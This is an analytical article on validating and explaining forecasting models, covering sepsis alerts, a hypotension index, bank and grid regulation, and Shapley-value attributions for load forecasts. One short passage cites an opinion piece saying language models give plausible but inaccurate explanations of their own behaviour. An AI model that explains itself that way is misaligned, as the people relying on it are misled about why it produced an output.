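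The AUROC of 0.62 is strict in a different way, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. This compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so giving higher scores in the early hours, when most sepsis begins, doesn't raise the result. Wong and colleagues don't describe separating predictions by hour, and their AUROCs per prediction were between 0.75 and 0.86 at a four-hour horizon. Local tuning at their four sites probably also explains some of the difference.

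When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They explain that patients who will develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and muting then hides a later, better-timed one. A hospital that mutes alerts to protect its staff can therefore miss some of the most useful ones.

Whether a hospital should count patients or alerts depends on how staff respond to an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list until discharge, counting patients is reasonable, and at Wong and colleagues' sites four to eight high scores would correspond to one true case over the rest of the stay. If every alert sends a nurse to the bedside, each one takes time, so the hospital should count the alerts that remain after any muting, over the next few hours.

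### From better warnings to fewer deaths

A correct alert helps a patient only if someone sees it and treats the patient sooner because of it, and the earlier treatment works. The AUROC does not measure any of these things. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of models for emergency care, measured clinical outcomes after hospitals began using alerts.

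Some models do predict well in new places. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 past emergency encounters at another organisation. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* reports AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25. The test is good evidence that a model can stay accurate in another health system, but it didn't measure whether care improved.

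The best-known evidence on patient outcomes comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and identified 6,877 with sepsis before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among the identified patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

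That is a large difference, measured in routine care. But all the patients had an alert, and the study compares those whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts didn't. Clinicians may respond faster when the signs of sepsis are clear or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival without the system. The study's adjustment accounts only for factors in the records.

Staff responded to most TREWS alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that they entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The version at one hospital issued an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which gives up some warning time but should make each alert more believable.

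*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis and alerts nurses. In-hospital mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to a review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. Better treatment may be the reason, but alerts can also change who gets diagnosed. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose another 100 mild cases, all of whom survive, mortality falls from 15% to 13.6% even though no lives were saved.

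A 2026 preprint on Epic's model, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, avoids this problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. The study used 86,884 encounters from before the alerts went live to predict outcomes for the next 14,254 had there been no alerts. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with a predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, which is some evidence against the fear that alerts cause overtreatment.

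The drop in mortality looks too large to be due to the model alone. There were about 87 fewer deaths than the 259 predicted. Kamran and colleagues note that sepsis contributes to roughly one in three hospital deaths in the United States, which would be about 86 of the 259. To explain the whole drop, the alerts would have had to prevent practically every death involving sepsis. Other things probably changed as well. The period with alerts ran from late August to 26 December 2024, so it missed the worst of the winter, and the study had no comparison hospital without the model.

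Randomized trials account for such differences, and their results are mixed. In one trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an alert in the electronic record combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks, a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the forecast and how much from the pharmacist. In a trial at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients with a machine-learning alert received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, but the median time was only four minutes shorter.

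*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial of a septic-shock alert that found no benefit. The sites switched on the alert one after another in random order. In one condition 39.0% of patients received early sepsis treatment, compared with 38.9% in the other, and the alert had no material effect on shock or time to antibiotics.

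These trials were too small to determine the effect on deaths. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase and the delay causes it, treating patients 42 minutes sooner would lower a mortality rate of 15% to about 14.6%. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group to detect such a difference reliably.

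A forecast with modest accuracy can still be useful if a good response follows it. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, had an average AUROC of 0.79 in a meta-analysis reported by TechTarget. At one hospital, a high score prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient. Researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should have been almost equally ill, and found that the discussions reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. That estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, but the method is much fairer than comparing different years, or fast responses with slow ones.

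### The dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index forecasts only minutes ahead, usually during surgery. Edwards Lifesciences, a medical-device company, developed it to warn anaesthetists before a patient's blood pressure falls too low. Hypotension here means a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. The proprietary software analyses the pressure wave in an artery and produces a score from 0 to 100. In the original validation, Hatib and colleagues (2018) reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions 15 minutes ahead.

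Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argued that the choice of test data had inflated such results. Hatib and colleagues took their examples without hypotension from periods when blood pressure stayed above 75 mmHg, but set no such limit on the examples that preceded hypotension. A pressure of 70 mmHg could therefore appear in the test only if hypotension followed, and an alarm that sounded at any pressure below 75 mmHg would never have been false.

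Suppose anaesthetists see a pressure between 65 and 75 mmHg on 100 occasions, and hypotension follows on 30 of them. A test built this way keeps the 30 and discards the other 70. An alarm that sounds every time would be right 30 times out of 30 in that test, but 30 times out of 100 in the operating theatre. Leaving out doubtful cases can be sensible when training a model, because it gives clear examples of both outcomes, but in a test it removes the cases in which an anaesthetist most needs help.

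The criticism is also a reason to test whether the index predicts hypotension better than the current blood pressure, which is already on the monitor. Mulder and colleagues (2024) tested this during non-cardiac surgery and found that an alarm based on mean arterial pressure was as effective as the index.

Two randomized trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index, published in 2020, reached different results. Both measured how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over the operation. Wijnberge and colleagues randomized 68 patients and found a median of 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it. Maheshwari and colleagues randomized 214 patients and found 0.14 mmHg in both groups, but clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. The first trial shows that an alarm combined with a treatment plan can reduce hypotension. It can't show that the index was better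 than an alarm set slightly above 65 mmHg, because the control group had no such alarm.

### What access to the models would have settled

Version 1 of Epic's model was a regression, simple enough that anyone with its list of inputs and weights could have seen that antibiotic orders raised the score. Together with Epic's definition of onset, that would have been enough to suspect leakage before any hospital used the model, but Epic kept the model's details secret.

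Kamran and colleagues used stored scores and the times of clinicians' orders to find out how much the leakage mattered at Michigan. They did this without Epic's code, and they couldn't have learned it from the list. Version 2's AUROC was 0.82 at one health system and 0.92 at another, which nobody could have worked out from its decision trees because it depends on the patients. Singh argued for open-source models partly because outsiders can validate them more easily. For validation, being able to run a model on one's own records is more useful than an explanation of how it works.

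The dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index is similar. Enevoldsen and Vistisen could make their case from the published description of the test data. Researchers need more to measure the size of the bias: the index and the blood pressure for every minute of many operations, including the minutes the original validation left out. With the formula, they could also hold the current pressure fixed and check how much the rest of the wave changes the score.

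With the weights of version 1, Kamran and colleagues could have run the same kind of experiment. They could have removed the contribution of antibiotic orders, recalculated every patient's score and measured how much of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from those orders. Without the weights, they had to build a second model and assume that earlier, sparser data would affect both models equally.

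## Who asks for explanations of forecasts, and for what reasons

People want explanations of forecasts for different purposes, and an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. The weights of Epic's first sepsis model would have helped researchers measure how much it relied on doctors' orders, but they would not have helped a nurse with three alerts and time for one visit.

### What each person needs to know

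An operator deciding whether to override a forecast mainly needs to know what information the forecast already reflects. Suppose tomorrow's forecast peak is 140,000 MW, and the operator knows that school closures will cut demand by 4,000 MW. If the schools were open until today, she should subtract the full 4,000 MW. If they have been closed all week and the model uses recent demand, its forecast may already be 3,000 MW lower, and subtracting the full amount would make it 3,000 MW too low. She would also want to know which temperature was fed into the model and whether its data included any days that cold. She has a few minutes to decide, so an account of the network's layers wouldn't help.

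A validator looks for faults in a model before or after it goes into use, and has weeks to do so. Explanations of single forecasts are of limited value for this work because the validator is looking for faults that affect many forecasts, such as a sepsis score that rises whenever a doctor orders antibiotics. To find them, the validator needs the development data and, above all, the ability to run the model on chosen inputs.

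A regulator assigning responsibility after a failure needs records of which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it forecast and who changed the result. If staff lowered a correct forecast, the regulator can establish that their decision was at fault without understanding the model. To decide whether the company should have foreseen the failure, the regulator also needs to know what reasonable tests would have revealed.

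Patients and customers need reasons that they can check and dispute. Some grid operators pay factories to cut their electricity use during shortages, based on a forecast of what each factory would otherwise have used. If the forecast is 10 MW and the factory uses 7 MW, it gets paid for 3 MW. If a new model forecasts 9 MW instead, the payment falls by a third. Operators often use an average of recent similar days as the forecast, which the factory can recalculate from its own meter readings. It couldn't recalculate a neural network's forecast this way, so it would need to know at least which readings the model used and how a different reading would have changed the result.

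The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment of a woman who had wanted a mobile phone contract. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It said that telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough.

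### What US bank supervisors accept

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that two of them had issued in 2011. The new text is the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable in itself, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. However, a footnote preserves their power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

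A column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, warns banks against reading this as freedom to do nothing. It notes that the Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, despite being labeled guidance. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the Act defines a rule broadly enough to include non-binding guidance. The footnote is a better reason to expect examiners will still ask how a bank tests its models.

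Banks normally validate a model by examining its design and comparing its outputs with outcomes. Examining the theory behind the design is important for some models, but the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Because the guidance presents benchmarking as an alternative to interpretability measures, a bank could compare a neural network with GARCH and an ensemble of decision trees and document the results without ever explaining how the network works.

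The agencies expect more of a bank when a vendor supplies the model. They acknowledge that the bank may not receive the code, data or method, but they still describe sound practice as understanding the model's design, development data and performance. A bank using a public foundation model can download every parameter but may still know little about how the developers selected the training data.

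### Whether a forecaster counts as generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. They don't define "generative" or "agentic", so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a pretrained forecaster.

In the technical sense, a generative model learns a distribution and draws samples from it. The original Chronos, released in 2024, does this by converting measurements into tokens, as a language model does with text, and sampling one possible future after another. Toto also samples trajectories. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, arguably covered such models too, because it defined generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to generate synthetic content.

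But banks have simulated possible futures for decades. A GARCH model can generate 10,000 price paths for the next ten days, and the guidance expressly covers traditional statistical models. The guidance also defines a model in general terms, as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and this fits any forecaster whose output is in dollars. A test based on sampling would exclude the original Chronos, which samples its forecasts, but include Chronos-2, which returns quantiles in one pass, even though a bank could use them for the same task.

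How the output is used seems a better test. Validation methods are designed to compare a forecaster's samples with what later happened, and a bank can do this, but a paragraph of generated text has no single correct outcome to compare it with. By that test, the guidance covers both versions of Chronos. A pipeline in which a language model chooses among forecasters would be harder to classify and may well count as agentic.

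The answer matters little in practice for value at risk, because separate rules require permission and daily backtests for a model that sets capital. It could matter more for forecasts of, say, deposit withdrawals, where a bank might use the exclusion to justify lighter validation. Even then, the agencies expect the bank to determine suitable controls through its own governance. The three agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of them, the OCC.

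### Rules for power grids and medical software

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output and the people overseeing the system can override it. Providers must also disclose the system's accuracy and known risks. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity and AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. An amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the grid systems and 2 August 2028 for the medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

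Most demand forecasts probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. A day-ahead demand forecast fits this description poorly, since the operator can't schedule plants without one. A model that predicts dangerous overloads and disconnects equipment fits it much better.

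The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but this right doesn't cover critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because of a bad forecast can't use it. The right also doesn't cover AI systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, although it can apply to systems for emergency triage. The people who operate the forecasters considered here therefore have stronger rights to information than most of the people affected by them.

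In US law, by contrast, explanation can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on the exemption for some software that gives a single recommendation. Time pressure still counts against an exemption, because a clinician responding to an urgent alert may have no time to review its basis. The exemption also excludes software that analyses physiological signals, so the Hypotension Prediction Index can't qualify however well its developer explains it.

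Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption from FDA review needs evidence of safety and effectiveness, which a developer can supply even for an opaque model. Explanation and validation are partly substitutes, because a developer can avoid that review if clinicians can check the software's reasoning themselves. This depends on clinicians doing so, and staff who barely have time to acknowledge alerts may not.

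NERC's mandatory standards require certified operators to staff the control desks and act to keep the grid reliable, whichever tools they use. A nonbinding 2024 NERC white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, also treats AI as support for operators. The standards make clear who must answer for a decision, but they don't ensure that the operator has enough information to know when a forecast is wrong.

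### Audits and surveys

State regulators have only begun to find out which models utilities use. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies. After that, reports are due twice a year, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026). The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about how well any system works, although the headline of *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit.

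The commission's concerns include poor transparency, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", as quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Its definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this covers an ordinary regression for electricity demand as well as a neural network. That breadth is useful because an inventory limited to fashionable methods could miss the forecasts utilities depend on most. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and a ratepayer advocate asked state regulators for a similar review in October.

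The expert whom Wilden quoted said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI system's actions. This was an informed opinion about AI systems in general and wasn't based on a survey. An opinion piece in Utility Dive warns that utilities may be unable to explain an AI tool's decisions to auditors, but the tool it discusses monitors computer networks for attacks. The piece recommends recording each decision as the tool makes it.

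The evidence from finance is more systematic. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of these, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators linked the gaps in understanding partly to models bought from other companies. However, the firms judged their own understanding, and the survey covered all uses of AI, not just forecasting.

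Clinicians tend to prefer explanations when researchers offer them. *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator* (Diprose et al., 2020) reports a survey sent to 1,315 physicians, of whom 170 completed it. The survey described a difficult diagnosis and showed the calculator's output with and without explanations, and 88% of respondents preferred an output with an explanation. But only 13% of the physicians responded, perhaps those most interested in the subject, and a preference in an imagined case doesn't show that explanations lead to better decisions.

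Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine for *What Clinicians Want*. The clinicians wanted to see which facts about the patient a prediction was based on, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to others. By "explanation" they meant something narrower than an account of how a model works, though ten interviews can't establish how common this view is.

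The evidence on what explanations utility staff want is mostly anecdotal. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* describes a panel that wanted to know, before sending out a crew, why an AI system had flagged a possible equipment defect. A photograph with the suspected crack marked on it might be enough. A demand forecast can't be explained this way, because nobody can inspect tomorrow's demand.

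Researchers seldom check whether explanations work for the people they are meant to help. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, supported their claims with tests on people, according to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report. The team had expected 30% to 40%. Some of the other papers may describe tools for developers or purely mathematical results, for which such tests matter less.

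### Two accurate models in a storm

Some people want explanations of forecasts and some laws require them, but neither fact shows that opacity makes forecasts more dangerous. The main argument that opacity adds danger starts with two models that have equally good records.

Suppose demand on a winter morning is 130,000 MW minus 1,000 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, or 100,000 MW at 30°F. One model applies this rule to the forecast temperature. A second model uses only the calendar and forecasts 100,000 MW for every January weekday. If weather forecasts are typically off by 2°F, the temperature model is typically off by 2,000 MW. If January mornings typically differ from 30°F by about 2°F, the calendar model is typically off by about the same amount. Then a storm lowers the temperature to 5°F, and demand rises to 125,000 MW. The temperature model is still off by about 2,000 MW, but the calendar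 model's forecast is 25,000 MW too low.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many models can fit the same training data and score equally well on ordinary test data, yet behave differently on other data. In one experiment, the researchers trained recurrent networks to predict kidney injury from patient records, changing only the random starting values and the type of recurrent unit. The networks scored similarly on ordinary test data, but when the researchers altered the time of day in the records and the blood tests included, some networks' predictions changed much more than others'.

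Average accuracy can't distinguish the calendar model from the temperature model, but plotting their errors against temperature could, because the calendar model does worst on days when the temperature is furthest from normal. Real January temperatures also vary by far more than 2°F, so it would soon be clear if a model ignored them.

Two models are harder to tell apart if they respond to temperature in the same way down to 15°F, the coldest morning in their data, and differ only below that. A typical ensemble of decision trees gives the same forecast at 5°F as at 15°F, because none of its yes-or-no tests distinguish between temperatures below the coldest in its data. A regression extends its line, so at 1,000 MW per degree the two forecasts for the storm would be 10,000 MW apart. No analysis of past errors could have shown which was right. PJM's models had this kind of problem before Winter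 Storm Elliott, because their three years of training data included no comparable cold.

The validator can still discover the difference without understanding either model, by running both with a lower input temperature and comparing the forecasts. This shows what each model would forecast in a storm, but deciding which one to believe requires outside knowledge, such as whether electric heaters in the area would already be running at full power at 15°F, in which case demand couldn't rise much further. A readable model makes it easier to apply such knowledge, because an engineer can compare its assumptions directly with how buildings and heaters work.

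Testing also can't cover every case. With 20 inputs at five levels each, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. If a regression only adds up the effects of its inputs, 20 coefficients determine its forecast for every combination. A neural network's forecast for a cold, windy holiday may differ from the sum of its separate responses to cold, wind and holidays, and a validator who hasn't tested that combination won't know.

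Foundation models add another difficulty. Chronos-2 infers the effect of temperature from the history in its input, so its response to cold in January could differ from what a utility found when testing it in October, even though its parameters are the same. The utility would have to repeat the test with recent data before each storm. That is feasible, but an engineer needs to check a regression's temperature coefficient only when someone re-estimates it.

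The benchmarking that US bank regulators accept doesn't solve this if banks run it only on ordinary past data. Two models that agree in calm markets would appear to confirm each other. Comparing them on simulated crises is more informative, because disagreement shows that the past data don't determine how a model should behave in a crisis. Agreement is less informative, because both models could make the same mistake.

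### When many users share a model

Suppose ten neighbouring grid operators each have a model that fails badly in one storm in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five operators fail in the same storm is about one in 16,000. If all ten use one model and it fails for everyone at once, the chance is one in 20. The average number of failures per storm is 0.5 in both cases, but simultaneous failures are worse because an operator short of power can often import some from its neighbours. During Winter Storm Elliott, Duke and TVA had to cut off customers after losing imports. In practice, failures are never fully independent, because the operators face the same weather and may buy the same weather forecasts.

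The US Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods. But this advice covers only a bank's own models, and a bank can't easily find out how many of its competitors use the same forecaster.

Using models from two companies may not protect against forecast failures, because both models can fail on the same series. Jander and colleagues gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 artificial series from six generators, changing one property at a time while keeping the random noise the same. Each series had 200 steps of history and 200 steps to forecast. Both models handled regular waves well, but both failed suddenly on a series that repeatedly rose for a fixed number of steps and then fell for the same number. TimesFM-2.5 also failed on a series that built up to a threshold and then dropped to zero. Jander and colleagues suggest the models'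 training data may explain these results.

They also report that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a high value to be followed by another high value. This result is doubtful. If 30% of each deviation from the average carries over to the next step, the best central forecast shrinks to 0.2% of the last deviation after five steps, so a good forecast should be almost flat. Persistence measured on such a forecast mostly reflects tiny, smooth wiggles, which look highly persistent. The sudden failures are harder to dismiss, though at the slowest setting the history contained only one full rise and fall, which gives any model little to learn from.

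A shared model also has safety advantages. Many users can together pay for a thorough set of tests that none could afford alone, and a utility that discovers a fault can warn all the others. This works only if users report faults and know which version they are running, so the inventories that New York has ordered could help.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on opaque models if an interpretable one would do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards. A simple explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the user doesn't know which case that is.

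She also argues that underspecification can be useful. If the data allow many equally accurate models, some are probably simple enough to understand, and a utility could pick one whose response to cold makes sense to its engineers. She makes this claim mainly for data whose inputs already have a clear meaning, such as age or temperature, and it may hold less well for raw signals.

The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable forecasting model varies. In Simeone's test on Texas demand, seasonal ARIMA's errors were 12% to 19% larger than those of the three best foundation models. On the German feeders, averaging the last four weeks gave errors 39% larger than Chronos-2's. Someone could build a better interpretable model than either of these, so the true loss may be smaller. An interpretable model can still rest on a wrong assumption, as TVA's seasonal model did.

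The philosopher Alex John London argues instead, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), that careful evidence that a system is accurate for a defined use serves patients better than a requirement to explain it. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that plausible theories about the body have often led them to harmful treatments. External validation of the Epic model partly supports him, because it revealed how poorly version 1 performed.

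The comparison with drugs is imperfect, though, because a validated forecaster is more likely than a validated drug to stop working well. Aspirin acts on a human body that works much the same way from year to year, while a sepsis model depends on when doctors order tests, which a new hospital policy can change. Jander and colleagues also note that drug developers test a compound's effects in the laboratory before trying it on patients, so even in medicine the final trial isn't the only evidence. London's position is strongest when conditions are stable and outcomes arrive quickly, as with hourly electricity demand in ordinary weather, and weakest for rare storms and crashes.

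Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that understanding a model would be valuable but doubt that current methods make this possible. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that explanations of individual predictions can mislead clinicians. A heat map may highlight part of an X-ray without showing what about it mattered, and the viewer then supplies a plausible reason. They think explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults, and recommend thorough validation as the main safeguard. The same problem arises with attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a forecast. If last Tuesday's demand gets a high score, an operator still doesn't know whether the model treats it as a sign of cold weather or of closed schools.

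Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested part of this argument in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they also saw heat maps explaining those predictions. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. The heat maps therefore didn't reliably help clinicians notice that the model was wrong. A nurse who sees a list of reasons next to a sepsis score faces much the same task, although the study tested diagnosis from images rather than forecasting.

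Explanations in words can be even less reliable. Mint's opinion piece *Don't ask AI to explain itself* argues that when language models explain their own behaviour, they produce plausible stories instead of accurate accounts. Forecasters like Chronos-2 don't write explanations. But if an operator asks a language model why a demand forecast is high, the answer may describe what usually raises demand instead of what raised that forecast.

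Some of these objections apply only to explanations added after a model has made its decision. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, instead built concepts such as "close to another vehicle" into the calculation that determines a car's path. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report on the study, describes a car that stopped safely for a cyclist. The concept for a bicycle was barely active, and further analysis showed that the main planning network had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate backup system had stopped the car, so anyone judging only the outcome would have counted the stop as a success.

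Forecasts can hide errors in the same way. PJM's early forecast for 28 January 2026 looked only modestly wrong because unexpected cold had offset nearly half of the error. Finding the offset part required only the actual temperature and a rough estimate of how demand responds to cold, regardless of the type of model.

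## Explaining a forecast by changing its inputs

Anyone who can run a forecaster can learn about it without reading its parameters, by changing its inputs and comparing the forecasts. Attribution methods do this for one forecast at a time and score each input's contribution. The scores depend partly on choices made outside the model, such as which value the program substitutes for an input it hides.

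### Shapley values

Suppose a model forecasts a load of 100 GW with neither temperature nor recent load as an input, 120 GW with temperature alone, 110 GW with recent load alone and 140 GW with both. Shapley values divide the 40 GW increase between the two inputs by averaging what each one adds over the possible orders of adding them. Temperature raises the forecast by 20 GW if added first and by 30 GW if added second, so its Shapley value is 25 GW. Recent load raises it by 10 GW if added first and by 20 GW if added second, so its Shapley value is 15 GW.

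The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. With *n* inputs, and with f(*S*) as the forecast when the model receives only the inputs in the set *S*, the value for input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ f(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − f(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* in a random order. The values always add up to the difference between the full forecast and the forecast with no inputs, which is 40 GW here.

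These numbers are easy to misread. Without temperature, the forecast would fall by 30 GW, not by the 25 GW attributed to it. The 25 GW also doesn't measure how the forecast would change if tomorrow were two degrees warmer. An operator who doubts the weather forecast can find that out by changing the temperature and running the model once more.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a forecast for every subset of the inputs, and *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Eight weeks of hourly load data contain 1,344 inputs, too many for an exact calculation. Researchers either combine the inputs into a few groups or estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the orders in which inputs can be added.

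### Hiding parts of the input to a load forecast

Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology applied the grouped version to two foundation models in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). They explained a year of day-ahead forecasts for TransnetBW, which runs the high-voltage grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They used seven groups of inputs: four stretches of past load, a marker for holidays and Sundays, temperature, and sunlight strength. Seven groups have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, few enough to run them all.

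Most models can't run with an input missing, so explanation programs usually fill the gap with values from other days. Chronos-2 accepts incomplete inputs, so the program can hide the oldest load values by shortening the history, a later stretch by marking its values as missing, and the temperature by leaving it out. The other model, TabPFN-TS, treats a time series as a table, so the program hides data by deleting rows. When the program hides everything, it uses the average load over roughly the past year as the forecast.

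One explanation took about 5 seconds with Chronos-2 and 367 seconds with TabPFN-TS. Every additional group doubles the number of runs. At the same speed per run, 20 groups would take Chronos-2 nearly 12 hours and TabPFN-TS about 35 days.

The table gives each group's share of the total attribution over the year, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

| Input | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
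|---|---|---|
| Load more than four weeks old | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Load from weeks 2 to 4 | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load from days 2 to 7 | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load from the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Holidays and Sundays | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Sunlight | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Both models responded to the weather as engineers would expect. The temperature input raised the forecast when it was below 15°C and colder than the day before. Less sunlight also raised the forecast, because rooftop solar panels then supply less of their owners' demand. Chronos-2 predicted the weekly drop on Sundays mainly from past load, while TabPFN-TS relied on the Sunday marker. Their average errors were close, at 156 and 163 MW, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed this difference.

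An input with a small share of the attribution can still improve accuracy substantially. Holidays, temperature and sunlight together account for 11% of Chronos-2's attribution, but including them cut its average error by 27%, from 214 MW to 156 MW. The shares measure how far each input moves the forecast away from the yearly average, and most of that movement is the ordinary daily rise and fall, which the model can copy from past load. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the test used weather data reconstructed afterwards instead of weather forecasts.

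Hertel and colleagues explained only the median forecast. An operator who schedules plants for the 90th percentile needs scores for that quantile. The same 128 runs of Chronos-2 could supply them, since each run returns all 21 quantiles.

They conclude that foundation models can be "transparent and reliable tools" for energy forecasting because the explanations match what engineers know about electricity demand. This agreement is useful evidence about the models, but an inaccurate explanation can also match expectations.

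### Inputs that repeat one another

Chronos-2's four stretches of past load received nearly equal shares of the credit, although one covers a single day and another most of a year. Hertel and colleagues take this as a sign that recent information is important, but it could also mean that the stretches contain much the same information. If the model could learn the daily cycle from any one stretch and gained nothing from the other three, the stretch added first would get all the credit. Each stretch comes first in a quarter of the possible orders, so each would receive 25%, even though hiding any one of them would leave the forecast unchanged.

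A model that needed all four stretches equally would also produce equal shares. The 128 forecasts could distinguish the two cases because they include forecasts made with only one stretch hidden.

Methods that hide one input at a time would give all four stretches a score of zero in this example. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, found that such methods score inputs too low when those inputs can replace one another. In their tests on forecasters of weather, transformer oil temperature and exchange rates, Shapley values identified more reliably which inputs the models' accuracy depended on. TempShap scores every variable at every time step. With 14 weather variables over 24 hours, that makes 336 inputs, so it samples random orders of the inputs instead of running every combination.

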